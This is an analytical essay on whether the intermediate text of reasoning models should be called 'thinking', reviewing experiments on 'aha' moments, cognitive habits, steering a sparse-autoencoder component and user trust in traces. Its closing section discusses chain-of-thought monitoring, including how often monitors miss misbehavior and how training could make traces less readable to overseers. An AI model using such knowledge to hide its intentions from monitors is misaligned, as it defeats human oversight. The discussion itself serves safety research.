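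That comparison makes the changes look worse than they are, because about five sixths of them occurred on a sliding-car puzzle that the model almost never solved. On mathematics the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and the gap shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. Even this smaller gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model is more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

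d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also forced the issue. They asked the model each mathematics question again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. On cryptic crossword clues the gain was only half a point. In a follow-up, the researchers tried three different wordings of the request. Without a second attempt that made no such request, though, we can't tell how much asking the model to reconsider contributed. Still, the result fits Kambhampati's own idea of a prompt augmentation quite well, since the sentence contains no information about the problem and yet makes a correct answer likelier.

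#### Whether there is anything for "aha" to report

Kambhampati and colleagues write that a person's "aha" can indicate a sudden change of internal state, but that models "do not have any such internal state". The forward pass after "aha" differs from the one before it only because the context contains one more token.

The point about the extra token is true of standard models, but it rules out only a hidden state that persists independently of the text, not all state.

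A chess program that evaluates each position from scratch, with no memory of earlier ones, can still change its evaluation from "losing" to "winning" after a single move. Similarly, a network that has just processed the crucial line of a solution may have activations that represent the problem as solved, when the activations one line earlier did not. "Aha" could be a report of that sudden change in internal state.

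There is good evidence that activations can carry information of this general kind. Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate results of sums from them, and Ye and colleagues used a probe to predict, usually correctly, which quantities a model would need. But nobody seems to have established whether "aha" reflects similar information. A model may write the word just because people often write it at that point in a solution. Researchers could check whether the activations indicate a newly found error or solution before "aha" becomes likely, and whether the word becomes rarer when there is nothing to find.

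### Good habits and imaginary voices

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to studies that find mental habits or personalities in traces. They compare such analyses to judging software by counting its lines of code. Their objection is fair to some of this research, but they overlook the experiments.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, wanted to know why two models of the same size gained so differently from the same reinforcement learning. The task was Countdown, in which the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 might have to make 32. (One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Qwen-2.5-3B ended at about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B at about 30%. Even before training, Qwen's traces contained more of four habits:

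- **Verification:** checking a result against the target.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** splitting the problem into smaller ones.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the target.

The researchers then trained Llama briefly on example traces that displayed these habits before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. When they used examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at about 30–35%. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong solutions worked as well as those that reached correct ones.

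The researchers changed the text in the training examples and measured the effect, rather than only interpreting what the text seemed to mean. The placeholder condition makes it unlikely that length alone explains the gain. A failed search can consist mostly of correct sums and sensible checks, so the result with wrong solutions doesn't show that content is irrelevant.

The word "cognitive" adds something that the experiment didn't test. "Verification" can be a plain description, because a line like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" visibly compares a product with a target. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing such remarks and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so it could evidently search without the phrases that make a trace sound thoughtful.

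#### "Societies of thought"

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim, in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, that reasoning models do better because they simulate a conversation among several perspectives. They collected traces for 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count the voices in each trace and fill in a personality questionnaire for each voice. In a trace about rewording the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven voices. The one that guarded the sentence's original meaning scored low on agreeableness and high on neuroticism. By these measures, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had much more varied voices than comparable models without reasoning training.

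The objection about reading meaning into text applies fully here. To validate the method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the tokens to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that Gemini can separate real speakers, but not that a text full of "but" and "wait" has more than one, since one person arguing with themselves on paper could produce the same text. A better control would be private notes by single authors who question themselves a lot.

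Their second experiment, which doesn't depend on counting voices, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into thousands of components, on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. One component, number 30939, tends to become active on words like "Oh!" in conversations. When the researchers strengthened it at every token, accuracy on 1,024 Countdown problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and when they pushed it in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model check its results and abandon failing attempts more often. Other components chosen at random helped much less.

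Kambhampati and colleagues describe this study only as an analysis of text by a language model, which leaves out its best evidence. The experiment also bears on their claim about internal states, because it found one associated with expressions of surprise that affects whether the model solves the problem.

But it doesn't follow that the model is surprised, or that anyone in it is having a conversation. Another language model described the component as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". The finding is less exotic if we call the component by its number, 30939, which is the kind of name McDermott recommended. Strengthening component 30939 makes the model write "wait" and try something else, which is a good policy in a game where you can keep guessing until the numbers work out. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) make a similar complaint in *Reify This*, accusing interpretability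 research in general of treating statistical abstractions as real things.

In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues trained small models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers, and then applied reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, the Qwen model scored about 38% if trained on dialogues and 28% if trained on monologues. The gap was larger for Llama, at 40% and 18% after 150 steps. The dialogues may have worked better because they contained more of Gandhi and colleagues' habits, such as challenges and second attempts. Training on monologues with as many of these habits would test whether the conversation itself adds anything.

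### Whether traces create false trust

The third premise is about harm, and Kambhampati and colleagues support it mainly with an experiment by their own group. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but usually couldn't solve the problems.

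Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a base payment of $3. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's raw trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

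| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The last column is the study's measure of false trust. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces significantly increase false trust compared with showing the answer alone. The position paper repeats this conclusion and adds that users become more likely to accept incorrect answers.

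The table doesn't support this. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw nothing (54.0% and 54.2%), and accepted right answers more often. By the study's own measure, false trust was lower with a trace than without one, and highest in the group that saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues attribute that to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups' knowledge was just as limited. Even among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, those who saw the trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer.

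The study's favorable result for two-sided arguments is also uncertain. Acceptance of wrong answers was about 7 points lower with these arguments, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

After each question, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces. The model that wrote those arguments had played no part in producing the answers, so participants found a justification written afterwards more informative about the process than the text R1 generated before answering.

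The other result, inferred from the published percentages, is that people accepted about 84% of the wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with about 22% when they found it unhelpful. A convincing trace may persuade people of a wrong answer. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so those who already believed the answer may have rated the trace more favorably.

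Other experiments suggest that showing traces affects how people feel about an answer more than how well they judge it. *Explaining Too Much?* reports a preregistered experiment in which 559 people solved ten problems in the style of a law school admission test. Those who saw a summary of the model's trace beside its answer trusted the model more than those who saw only the answer, but they did no better on the problems. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 68 people, trust was higher when the explanation was correct and when it expressed certainty.

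None of these experiments tests the premise as stated, because the premise is about what the text is called and they varied only what people saw. A direct test would show everyone the same text, labeled "thinking" for half of them and "intermediate tokens" for the rest. If both groups trusted the wrong answers equally, renaming the text would not protect anyone, and developers would have to consider whether to show it at all.

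### Whether the words misdirect research

The position paper's clearest example of misdirected research is treating trace length as a measure of effort, and the evidence mostly supports that criticism. Its other main example is work on making traces readable. Kambhampati and colleagues write that accuracy got worse when DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero to write tidy English. But the retraining changed several things at once, and DeepSeek found only a slight loss from its reward for keeping to one language.

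Pradeep Dasigi of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who has helped train open reasoning models, shares some of the concern. He told Quanta Magazine that researchers who take traces too seriously may be leaving "some opportunities unexplored". One would be to let models pass themselves vectors of numbers that don't correspond to any word. Kambhampati and colleagues say this has improved accuracy in some studies.

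But researchers have also used human vocabulary to arrive at useful experiments. Gandhi and colleagues looked for backtracking because good problem solvers do it, and found a way to make a model learn much faster. Kim and colleagues started from theories about how groups of people argue, and found a component that doubled a model's score. Both interpretations may be too generous, and nobody knows what the same effort would have produced with different vocabulary.

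### The case for the ordinary words

Quanta Magazine's essay accepts that "reasoning" and "chain of thought" are wishful mnemonics but keeps using them. It compares them to "horsepower", which people use without imagining a horse in the engine. Researchers already use "chain of thought" this way, as a technical term for text they don't believe to be thought. The comparison is weakest for the general public, because many users are tempted to believe that they are reading a model's thoughts.

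Ordinary words can also express distinctions that the neutral ones can't. The term "intermediate tokens" covers both a row of dots and a correct proof. A writer will soon need a word like "reasoning" to describe the difference between a model that derives its answer from the proof and one that ignores it.

And the neutral words aren't entirely neutral. "Trace" can mislead in two ways:

- **It suggests a log.** Levy and colleagues point out that the tokens carry what the model needs in order to continue, "unlike a log", which records what has already happened. A reader who expects a log will look for a complete history that was never there.
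- **It suggests a leftover.** A footprint is a trace of a walk, and wiping it away doesn't affect the walk. Intermediate tokens go back into the model, and on long sequences of dependent steps it can't manage without them. In this respect "trace" makes the text sound less important than it is.

Kambhampati's group prefers the term "derivational trace", which has the further problem of implying a derivation when the group doubts that the text contains one. The position paper also describes DeepSeek-R1 as babbling and mumbling, which are human activities too.

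As a compromise, Levy and colleagues use "reasoning tokens" for the symbols as the model uses them and "reasoning text" for the same symbols as a person reads them in English. These terms keep the familiar word "reasoning" but separate two things that readers wrongly assume have the same meaning. They imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers but adds 10 to each number it writes down, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. These notes work perfectly as tokens, but someone who reads them as ordinary numbers will learn something false.

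The word "thinking" is least appropriate in commercial products, where it usually labels a summary by another model.

### Reading traces for safety

The choice of words matters most to people who hope to catch dangerous behavior by reading traces. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a large group from AI companies, universities and research institutes, argued that models which work in human language give overseers an unusual chance to see that a model intends to misbehave before it does so. They acknowledged that this monitoring will miss some misbehavior and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. They also asked developers to consider whether their training choices would make traces less informative.

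Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to rely on traces in safety-critical work without better evidence that the text corresponds to what the model computes. They would have users, third parties or dedicated programs verify the answers instead. They find it ironic that people who believe in readable traces call the connection between trace and answer "fragile" and ask developers to protect it. But calling the connection fragile implies that it exists, so it doesn't concede that the connection is an illusion.

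Where outside verification is possible, it is clearly better than reading the trace, because a program can check a plan or a proof regardless of how the model found it. But many requests have no such checker, and a correct answer can still be harmful. A trace might reveal that the model was also pursuing something nobody asked for, which checking the answer could miss.

A warning can be useful even if it often fails to appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something seriously wrong in 1% of its tasks, and that a monitor reading its trace detects this in 40% of those cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. When the monitor raises an alarm, the chance that something is wrong rises from 1% to about 29%. When it raises no alarm, the chance falls only to about 0.6%. The monitor would therefore be very useful to an overseer who investigates its alarms, but the absence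 of an alarm would add almost no evidence that a task was safe.

Most of the evidence that traces leave things out supports Kambhampati's warning against relying on a trace that shows no sign of misbehavior, but it doesn't show that an alarming trace is meaningless. To show that, researchers would have to find that models often write about misbehavior they have no tendency to carry out.

The two sides also want developers to do different things. Kambhampati and colleagues would let training shape the tokens purely for accuracy, even if the tokens stopped looking like language. That might produce more accurate models, but it could also remove the warnings that Korbak and colleagues want to keep. Kambhampati and colleagues would lose nothing they rely on, since verifying an answer doesn't require a readable trace.
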